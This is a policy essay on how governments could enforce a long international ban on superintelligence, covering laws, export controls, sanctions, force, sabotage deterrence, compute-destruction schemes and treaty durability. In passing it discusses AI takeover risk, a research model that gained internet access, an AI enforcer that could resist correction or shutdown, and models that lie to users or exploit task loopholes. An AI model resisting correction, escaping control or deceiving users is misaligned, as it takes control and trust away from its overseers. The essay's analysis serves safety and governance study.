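The ten years would not apply to a country that had secretly kept some of its chips. On the earlier figures, a covert project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' computing power would need five years for a stage that took those companies one year. If each tenfold reduction in computing power made research five times slower, the project would need about eleven years. The covert project could therefore finish before a country that had to rebuild everything, so dismantling would not remove the need to find hidden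 chips.

Scher and colleagues chose a more permissive agreement to balance effectiveness against what governments might accept, and to preserve safe use of existing AI models. They were optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a violator even if the chips remained. They conceded that their plan may not strike the best balance.

Their choice was easier to defend in 2025. The closer AI is to doing all of AI research when a halt begins, the less time a government has to respond if someone seizes the existing chips.

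Governments could also destroy only some of the chips. If each tenfold reduction in chips makes research three to five times slower, destroying 90 percent would make a one-year process take three to five years, and destroying 99 percent would make it take 9 to 25 years. The remaining chips could still run some existing AI services. Governments could start with the largest training sites, where inspectors have the most trouble ruling out a forbidden run.

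## Laws, sanctions and force as means of enforcement

Once governments find a violation, their options for stopping it depend on who the violator is. A government can arrest the head of a company on its own territory, but not the head of a rival state. Domestic law is quick and cheap to enforce, but it applies only within a country's borders. Military force can reach almost anyone, but it may start a war. A threat will not deter a violator who expects other governments to back down.

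### What national law can do

A government could enforce a ban within its own country as it enforces other laws. It could require a licence for training, order a company to stop, fine it, make it pay for harm or imprison people who broke the rules. Companies would have little reason to doubt these threats, since the government controls the police and the courts. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could make its AI companies slow down with essentially no preparation, although an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. National law does much less to restrain a secret project that the government itself runs.

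Fines are a weak deterrent when a company expects an enormous gain. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, set a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). One violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million. A hundred thousand H100 chips cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so that fine would add about 12 percent to their cost.

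Prison terms are more likely to deter the people a project depends on. Scher and colleagues want penalties severe enough to stop banned research and cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its AI causes. This gives companies a reason to prevent smaller accidents, but liability applies only after the harm, and no court could award damages after human extinction. Licensing applies earlier, but it depends on a regulator that can judge each application. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal oversight, argues that a requirement for approval before release would bind companies only as far as CAISI, the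 US government's AI testing centre, had the capacity to carry it out. It adds that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading companies to test.

Whistleblowers can alert a regulator to violations it would otherwise miss. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers, combined with harsh penalties, might be enough to check how American companies use their computing. The MIRI agreement makes retaliation against a whistleblower a violation. It does not offer rewards, because other countries might see them as payments to defect. But governments have openly accepted defectors before. A US law of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

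### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The table compares the proposals with what a long ban would need.

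| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | A long ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government staff inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Inspectors whom rival states accept |
| Rules before release | Government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal standards | Approval before training |
| Limits on the pace of development | The regulator may require them | Not directly | Not directly | Fixed limits that last for decades |
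| Countries covered | US | US | US | Every country that could build superintelligence |

The gaps are unsurprising because the sponsors want to make AI development safer, not stop it. The most important is that much of the control applies when a company is about to release a model. A ban has to act before training, because a dangerous model could do harm or be stolen before its release. The July FRONTIER Act also applied only to very large models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, its threshold was 10^26 operations, a hundred times the MIRI agreement's ceiling for a new model.

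The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a ban would need. Under the act, the regulator could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one such input, so the regulator might be able to use this provision to cap how much of it is used in training. Hashim and colleagues think the regulator could also use the act to forbid fully automated AI research.

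Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these as a targeted power for serious and immediate danger. Such a power is better suited to stopping an escaped model than to enforcing a ban, which must also stop training that looks harmless. A regulator free to tighten limits could also loosen them under the next president.

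A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders comes much closer to a long ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Taken literally, a permanent ban would also rule out the supervised development that is meant to be completed by 2040 under Plan A.

The US government reviews new models before release under Executive Order 14409, but the review is voluntary. In August five senators criticised it as unpredictable in a letter announced in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

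Even a strong American law would not stop foreign developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. In its illustrative figures, the US could use such a lead and well-run regulation to cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. But a lead of about a year would not protect a project lasting decades.

### When a company stops its own work

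OpenAI twice paused some of its own work in 2026. The first pause, which Axios reported on August 18 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, covered some reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks. The second came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered all training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

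A company can therefore stop within a minute once somebody with authority tells it to. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such a switch would not affect stolen weights that someone else was running.

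OpenAI decided when its pauses began and ended, and the pauses did not bind its competitors. A company has a strong reason to stop when it loses control of its own model, but much less reason when training is going well and the danger is years away, which is when a ban would have to hold. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

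### Export controls

Export controls restrain countries that cannot make their own chips. The US applies its controls to many chips made abroad because they depend on American technology. Controls on chipmaking tools matter more over a long delay, because a country that can't buy the tools will struggle to replace the chips it is denied. But these controls work slowly, because a country keeps what it bought before they began.

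Chinese companies have avoided the chip controls by smuggling chips and by renting computing power from foreign data centres that bought Nvidia chips legally. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop the renting. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas computing power entirely.

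Moonshot's forecast suggests that the rule would slow a determined developer without stopping it. But rented computing gives governments more control than exported chips do, because a data centre's operator can close a customer's account at once, while an exported chip may run for years. A coalition that wanted to share AI's benefits with countries outside the ban would therefore do better to rent them computing than to sell them hardware.

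Companies that lose sales because of export controls have a reason to weaken them. Davidson notes in the Forethought article on dry tinder that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Enforcement has also been uneven. When members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December 2026, he said he had not known that chips were reaching China through Megaspeed.

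The existing controls also target China, whose cooperation a ban needs most. Under the MIRI agreement, the US and China would instead enforce such controls together against countries outside the coalition.

### Sanctions

If export controls fail, the MIRI agreement provides for broader trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Large economies can take these steps against a small country with little harm to themselves, so the threat is credible.

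Sanctions rarely work quickly. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits in July 2015. During those eight and a half years, its stock of centrifuges grew from a few hundred to about 19,000. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34 percent of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape had re-examined the 40 successes listed in an earlier edition and accepted only five.

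Sanctions might stop a country that still needs ten years to build a chip industry, but they would probably come too late against one that already has the chips and needs only a few more months.

Sanctions would also be hard to use against the US or China, since each could veto them in the coalition's Executive Council. The 2015 Iran deal addressed a similar problem with a "snapback" clause. Any participant could allege a serious violation, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy the design, but would need to shorten the 30-day period.

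### Force against a rogue project

The MIRI agreement sets short deadlines for disputes. A country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then calls for an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. These steps take up to six days, plus however long the Council needs to decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

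If the Council finds a country in violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. The US and China could block such a finding as easily as they could block sanctions. A separate article therefore allows any member to act alone when it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. The member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

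The agreement requires force to be proportionate to the threat and, except in an emergency, a last resort. A member that attacks must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, and the Council reviews each attack. Scher and colleagues spell out these rules because they think the threat of force deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it.

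The legal basis for enforcement is weaker against countries that have not signed, because members can give up only their own right to object. The agreement relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies to armed attacks. Many lawyers extend that right to attacks that are about to happen, but a training run is hard to classify as one.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet software that wrecked many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that governments will use force to stop a weapons programme, but force has not reliably ended such programmes. Iraq began its secret enrichment effort after Israel bombed its reactor, and Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors after the 2025 strikes.

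A data centre is easier to attack than a buried enrichment plant, because it is large, fragile and usually above ground. But an attack destroys only the chips, and the violator may have copied the weights and methods elsewhere.

None of these precedents involved an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. If the US or China broke the ban, the other could use force only by risking nuclear war over a project whose danger it could not prove. A violator might doubt that its rival would take that risk. The threat of force is therefore most believable against the countries least able to build superintelligence.

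### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think fear of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no country would try to gain a monopoly on power through AI, because it would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first by secretly degrading its training runs and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres.

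Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the world was already approaching this situation. They proposed that governments make it more stable by announcing how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what the data centres were doing.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as it does with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence about how close its rival was to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold emphasises this uncertainty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Each country would also have a reason to hide, disperse and defend its computing hardware, which would make sabotage harder.

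A defender of MAIM could reply that sabotage need not mean open war. A training run that keeps failing sets its owner back months, and the owner may never learn who caused the failures. But if the owner does not know that a rival is responsible, the sabotage does not deter the next attempt.

The larger problem for a long ban is that MAIM is meant to prevent a monopoly, so it would not necessarily stop several countries from advancing towards superintelligence together. It could gain some time if a treaty collapsed, but it is a poor substitute for one.

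### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would make the threat of destruction more believable by arranging for it in advance. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each country keeps its new computing power where its rival can quickly destroy it. The arrangement is meant to work even if each expects the other to cheat:

1. The US puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. China puts its data centres in Canada, within reach of the US.
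2. American chips keep running only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from the US.
3. If one country detects that the other has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres.
4. The other country then does the same.

The plan treats chip factories and robot industries the same way, because a violator could otherwise use them to rebuild its data centres quickly. Both countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", out of reach of the attacks.

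In the Forethought article, Davidson describes three challenges for this scheme. The first is to detect a violation in time. With as much computing power as Plan A allows, an intelligence explosion might take only days. A violator could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse this task, but accepts that people who want to strengthen the monitoring also need to look for its weaknesses.

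The second challenge is to destroy the data centres in time. A violator might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Plan A could reduce this danger by barring each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within reach of the US and others within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them by itself. China and Europe could then start an intelligence explosion together, and the US could not stop it.

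Davidson worries most about the third challenge, whether a government would carry out its threat. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by sacrificing its own. By the late 2030s, the two countries could lose most of their physical economies. The destruction would not help China win a race afterwards either. Its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because most of the chips in cold storage would be American.

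An invented example shows what the threat depends on. Suppose China values the deal at 60 and mutual destruction at 30. If it lets the US go ahead, there is a chance p of a catastrophe worth zero. Otherwise China ends up rich but subordinate, which it values at 40. Destruction is the better choice if

30 > 40(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 25 percent. If the US has already copied its weights to a safe place and may win anyway, destruction might be worth only 20 to China, and p would have to exceed 50 percent. A new leader who worried less about unaligned AI might therefore decide not to act.

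But the US does not have to be certain of destruction to keep the deal. Suppose it also values the deal at 60, and values a successful breakout at 100 but sees a 20 percent chance of disaster, so the expected value of a breakout is 80. If China responds with probability e, and a response leaves the US with 30, breaking the deal is worth 80 − 50e. The US does better to comply whenever e is above 40 percent. The threat can therefore deter even if it might be a bluff. However, a 40 percent chance of a response would not make the world safe if the US misjudged and broke the deal anyway.

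Davidson's possible fix is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres if they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent in ten years and 26 percent in 30. A fully automatic system would have no one to catch a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he was the Soviet officer on duty and correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was wrong.

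Friedman raises the same danger in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Submarines with nuclear missiles can survive an attack, so their owner need not fire at the first warning. Friedman argues that data centres left deliberately exposed, by contrast, are valuable hostages that invite seizure, sabotage or a pre-emptive strike. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places instead of sovereign countries that might refuse to host targets.

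Governments could reduce the danger of a false alarm by first withholding the "continue" messages, which would stop the chips at once. The chips could restart within hours if the alarm proved false. Governments would resort to bombing only if the chips kept running or the owner refused an inspection. This helps only if the owner has not disabled the mechanism, but the first response would do little enough harm that a government might use it.

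Destroying chips would also do less economic damage under a ban that kept their number small, because less of the economy would depend on them. As computing power grows, Plan A's threat becomes harder to carry out and there is less time to do so. This is another argument for Davidson's alternative of holding back chips first.

### A single enforcer

Any arrangement between rival governments can fail if they hesitate or disagree. A single enforcer with enough power to stop every project would avoid that problem.

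In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered whether the enforcer could be an AI. This "AI nanny" would be moderately more intelligent than humans and would control a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission. To restrain it, Goertzel proposed that the nanny strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

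The difficulty is that the nanny would have to be aligned before anyone could safely build it:

1. To protect a project lasting decades, the enforcer must be able to find and stop any rival, including a nuclear-armed state.
2. An AI that could do this could probably also stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
3. Its makers would therefore have to know beforehand that it would enforce only what they intended, and that this would not change.
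4. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI that reliable, and alignment research needs the delay in order to find out.

Goertzel's restraints do not avoid this problem, because developers would have to instil each one correctly. An AI that misunderstood what most people would oppose could enforce its mistake everywhere. Anyone who knew how to build a safe AI nanny would already have solved much of the problem that the delay is meant to allow time for. Such an AI might take over enforcement late in a long project, and Davidson suggests that an aligned AI could perhaps uphold a ban indefinitely.

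AI can help with enforcement sooner if it is given less power. It could sort satellite images or check data centre records while people decided what to do, and its mistakes would waste inspectors' time or let a violation through. Davidson's automatic bombers fall between this kind of AI and a more powerful one, because their task is narrow but a single error could be disastrous.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention allowed small groups to cause mass destruction cheaply. He argues that civilisation might then survive only with effective global governance and much stronger preventive policing, which would have to stop almost everyone who tried to use the invention.

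To show what this might require, Bostrom imagines a device that everyone must wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. If the system cost around $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. Bostrom does not recommend building it now, and warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler could misuse a system built for good reasons.

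### Surveillance and concentrated power

A ban that works mainly through chips would need far less surveillance than Bostrom's device. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that Plan A primarily regulates specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Combining hundreds of small chips to match one H100 would be very inefficient. If the checking equipment works as its designers hope, inspectors can also check data centre records without reading customers' conversations.

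Restrictions on research are more intrusive because they apply to people. A government could stretch the definition of forbidden research to silence a critic. Researchers in authoritarian countries would have the least protection, especially because their own government could attend the interviews that the MIRI agreement provides for.

Democracies have misused surveillance powers too. After the attacks of September 2001, the US secretly collected the phone records of millions of people not suspected of anything. The public learned the extent of this in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. A ban could last several times as long as that programme.

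Some rules are easier for officials to abuse than others. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a fixed limit on how companies use computing applies equally to all of them. A fixed limit also makes bribery easier to detect. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Independent courts would also help, but the agreement could not create them in countries that lack them.

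Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but argue that the current course creates more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. The AI Futures Project also expects that such a group, or even one person, could have the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. A ban would prevent this while it held, and would give governments time to decide who should control such systems.

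This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely within years, because the race would then lead to extreme concentration of power if developers could control what they built, and to something worse if they couldn't. If superintelligence were many decades away, people would bear the burdens of surveillance long before the danger arrived. AI's progress in 2026 makes such a long wait less likely, but it does not justify every measure. Monitoring large data centres affects few people and prevents much of the danger.

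A failed ban could also concentrate power. Davidson fears that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and algorithms, and that if the deal then broke down, China might win the race and impose a global dictatorship. Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship. The MIRI agreement also gives up the American lead. It would not make better algorithms public, but it lets companies keep making chips, so if it collapsed, there could also be more chips for a race.

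Better algorithms could also make a ban more intrusive over time by giving governments a reason to monitor ordinary computers. Restricting thousands of researchers early could spare everyone else this monitoring.

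## Keeping the ban in place for decades and deciding when to end it

Even if governments can verify a ban and stop violators, they may later decide they no longer want it. Leaders change, new rivals emerge and technology advances, so a ban that lasts for decades has to survive many occasions when somebody could end it. Governments also need a way to end the ban deliberately, once the long project has succeeded or waiting has become riskier than ending it.

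### How yearly risks add up

A ban with a yearly risk of failure h has a (1 − h)^T chance of lasting T years. At 2 percent a year, the ban has about a 33 percent chance of failing within 20 years (1 − 0.98^20). For a 95 percent chance of lasting 20 years, the yearly risk can be no higher than about 0.26 percent (1 − 0.95^(1/20)).

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 40 years |
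|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 9% | 39% | 15% | 6% | 2% |

One Plan A author estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance, with wide error bars, that an international slowdown dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years. That is 8 to 10 percent a year, which is close to the bottom row.

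A constant h is too simple. The risk could fall as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to the rules, or rise as algorithms improve and people forget why they were afraid. The Plan A team's estimate of about a 50 percent chance of failure over the whole decade implies that the risk falls. If a deal has a 37.5 percent chance of failing in the first five years and a 50 percent chance of failing within ten, the yearly risk drops from about 9 percent in the first five years to about 4 percent in the next five. If the risk instead starts at 0.5 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, a 30-year ban has a 55 percent chance of lasting, compared with 86 percent if the risk stays at 0.5 percent.

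Some of the risk is concentrated at particular events, such as elections. If each US presidential election had a 5 percent chance of producing a president who left the agreement, the chance of this happening at least once in seven elections would be about 30 percent.

Nobody knows h, the yearly risk that the ban fails, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average estimate suggests. Suppose a ban is equally likely to be sturdy, with a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, or fragile, with a yearly risk of 8 percent. A ban with the average risk, 4.25 percent, would have a 27 percent chance of lasting 30 years. The actual chance is 47 percent, because a sturdy ban would have an 86 percent chance of lasting that long. If the ban lasted ten years, the probability that it is sturdy would rise from 50 to 69 percent, so governments could learn about h over time.

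The ban could fail without causing a catastrophe. If a country withdraws openly, others have some warning and may be able to negotiate a new deal, but they have no such chance if it runs a secret project that nobody finds.

### How long arms agreements have lasted

*Plan A* cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, as evidence that treaties can't last forever. The first took effect in 1994 and expired in December 2009. New START replaced it 14 months later and capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. International Intrigue's *The last US-Russia nuke pact dies* reports 328 inspections and about 25,000 notifications under New START.

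New START had a ten-year term and, as Lawfare explains, allowed a single five-year extension. The United States and Russia agreed on the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired and two weeks after Joe Biden became president. By then the pandemic had stopped inspections, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although the treaty had no clause that allowed this.

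Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for one more year. Trump's response in January, quoted in a Quincy Institute brief, was "If it expires, it expires." The treaty ended in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names two main obstacles to an extension: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American worries that the US arsenal was too small now that China, which was never a party to the treaty, was building up its own.

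New START limited warheads but left both countries with missiles that could carry more of them. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) says Russia can add warheads to its existing missiles more quickly and cheaply than it can build new missiles. The US can also add warheads, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) argued that it should keep preparing to do so during an extra year of limits. An AI ban that leaves chips in monitored data centres would likewise let countries expand AI development quickly after it ended. The collapse of one agreement can also encourage countries to abandon others. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) warned that without limits on the two largest arsenals, the case for restraint elsewhere would weaken.

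The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended because the US left it in 2019. The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. Meanwhile China, which was not a party, had built many such missiles. The US gave six months' notice before leaving. It had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in the same way in 2002, after President George W. Bush decided that the country needed defences the treaty did not allow. In *Trump's next goal*, Arms attributes the INF withdrawal and the later withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty to a preference for freedom of action over binding commitments.

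The Antarctic Treaty has lasted much longer. It took effect in 1961, at a dangerous stage of the Cold War, and remains in force. It has no expiry date, bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, lets members inspect each other's stations, and sets territorial disputes aside without settling them. It has probably also lasted because no new technology has made a military base in Antarctica especially valuable, so countries have little to gain from breaking it.

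An AI ban would be more like the nuclear treaties, because a government might expect an enormous advantage from leaving. The ABM, INF and START agreements each operated for about 30 years before ending, if the two START treaties are counted as one. That is three endings in about 91 years of operation, or a rate of 3.3 percent a year. At that rate, a ban would have a 72 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 37 percent chance of lasting 30.

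These are rough figures from a tiny sample, and they are probably too optimistic because they leave out treaties that the two countries signed but that never took effect, such as START II. They also count years when a treaty still existed but no longer worked properly, including New START's last six years, which had no inspections. But a government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has a reason to stay in an AI ban that it never had for a nuclear treaty.

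Careful drafting can remove some of these weaknesses. New START could be extended only once, so the two governments had to agree on a new treaty by 2026 or let it lapse. A ban without an expiry date would continue even if governments could not agree on a replacement. Withdrawal clauses also help. The MIRI agreement requires a departing member to spend a year neutralising its large chip clusters, twice the six months' notice that the US gave before leaving the INF Treaty. No clause can force a nuclear power to comply, but a withdrawal clause like this would make a violation obvious early.

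National law could also make leaving a treaty harder. Bush and Trump withdrew from the missile treaties without a vote in Congress. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI ban in the same way, although no court has tested the NATO law.

### A full halt or slow progress

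Plan A and Plan S both begin by stopping the training of new models. Plan A resumes training after about a year, while the MIRI agreement, a form of Plan S, would keep the halt for as long as the danger lasts. Plan A's preferred version of Plan S would halt progress for at least three to five years and then move more slowly than Plan A.

Their argument for Plan A runs roughly as follows.

1. A full halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade.
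2. A race would then resume, and its outcome would depend partly on how much safety work people had finished.
3. AIs at about the level of top experts could do much of that work faster than people alone.
4. Governments can supervise such AIs well enough to avoid a catastrophe.
5. So governments should use the time to build them.

The evidence for an early collapse is thin. One of Plan A's authors reports that deals of this sort often broke down in the team's wargames. Wargames are useful for finding ways a deal might fail, but the players risk nothing, so how often deals fail in them is weak evidence of how often real deals would. Most nuclear treaties that took effect lasted far longer than ten years. Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement might fail. They name outside countries and secret state projects as the main threats, and say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards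 would work.

It is also unclear which plan would last longer. The author who gave the 35 to 40 percent estimate guesses that a full halt is more likely to erode, because it would forgo better AI that would help people develop technologies to stabilise a deal. A critic replied that a complete stop is a line everyone can recognise, and that moving past it might weaken the deal. This reply seems right for the first few years, because governments can agree more easily on whether training has stopped than on whether a particular model is too capable.

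If the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would leave the world with better AI tools and more alignment research than a halt would. But it would also leave far more computing power for the new race, the "dry tinder" that Forethought warns about.

The sharpest disagreement is about how much AIs can help. Critics of Plan A argue that current AIs are not good at the tasks that hold alignment research back. They also doubt that dozens of companies would all supervise expert-level AIs properly for years. One writer who prefers Plan A concedes that the initial halt is harder to get wrong and that Plan A has a higher risk of catastrophe from scaling too fast.

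A simple model shows which of these beliefs matter most. Suppose that solving alignment takes 30 years under a full halt but only ten with help from expert-level AIs. Either deal has a chance h of collapsing each year, and Plan A adds a yearly chance c of losing control of the AIs. Plan S then succeeds with probability (1 − h)^30, and Plan A with probability (1 − h)^10 × (1 − c)^10. The two are equal when

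c = 1 − (1 − h)^2

which is roughly 2h. Plan A is better if c is lower than this. If AI help shortens the work only to 20 years, c has to be below about half of h.

| Yearly chance of collapse (h) | Plan S succeeds | Highest c at which Plan A is better, if it takes 10 years | Highest c at which Plan A is better, if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 55% | 4% | 1% |
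| 5% | 21% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 9% | 6% | 17% | 4.6% |

If AIs don't speed up the work at all, any chance of losing control makes Plan A worse. The model treats every collapse as a complete failure and uses the same h for both deals, so it can't settle the dispute. But it shows why people who agree about the danger of AI can still choose different plans. Someone who expects the deal to collapse soon will accept a fairly dangerous way to finish early that someone who thinks the deal could last would reject.

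Plan A says that people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and that more capable AIs would either help little with safety or add more danger than they removed. To make that case, a defender of Plan S would need evidence such as several years of successful inspections that continued after a change of president, or trials in which supervised AIs produced alignment research that later proved useless. The author who fears an early collapse thinks that if the probability of one were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better. Even then, this author would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain threats during the wait.

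To persuade MIRI, a defender of Plan A would have to show that an AI can solve the hard parts of alignment while it is still too weak to escape control, and that people can tell a real solution from a convincing wrong one. Researchers could test whether people can tell the difference by planting subtle errors in proposed solutions and counting how many the reviewers miss. Another critic, who thinks Plan A demands too much of government, said it would help if corruption in the US government fell sharply after the 2028 election and if there were signs that AI was starting to improve how the public reasons.

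The two plans overlap. If the body that runs a halt later approved more capable AIs, the result would be something like Plan A. One supporter of a halt describes it as Plan A with two or three further steps. Both plans require a halt, so governments could begin with one and decide how long to keep it once they saw how well inspections worked.

Public opinion may also affect the choice. In the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, one commenter thought Plan S had much more political momentum, and another repeated the argument that a deal against all AI progress could not last for millennia. Plan S is harder to compare with Plan A because nobody has worked it out as a scenario in as much depth. The AI 2040 team has invited others to write competing scenarios.

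### Objections to any pause

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would harm alignment research. Researchers learn by testing ideas on capable models, so a pause would leave them theorising about systems they could not build. Meanwhile chips and algorithms would keep improving, so AI would jump ahead when the pause ended.

Researchers would still have plenty to study in existing models. Scher and colleagues note that developers have not been able to stop their models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks, or giving answers that their safeguards are supposed to block. A supporter of the halt suggests that a team needing more computing power could apply to the international body, which could provide a data centre if independent researchers confirmed the need. But the objection still holds for problems that appear only in more capable systems, which would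 go unstudied during a long halt. The objection is weak if the long project is human enhancement.

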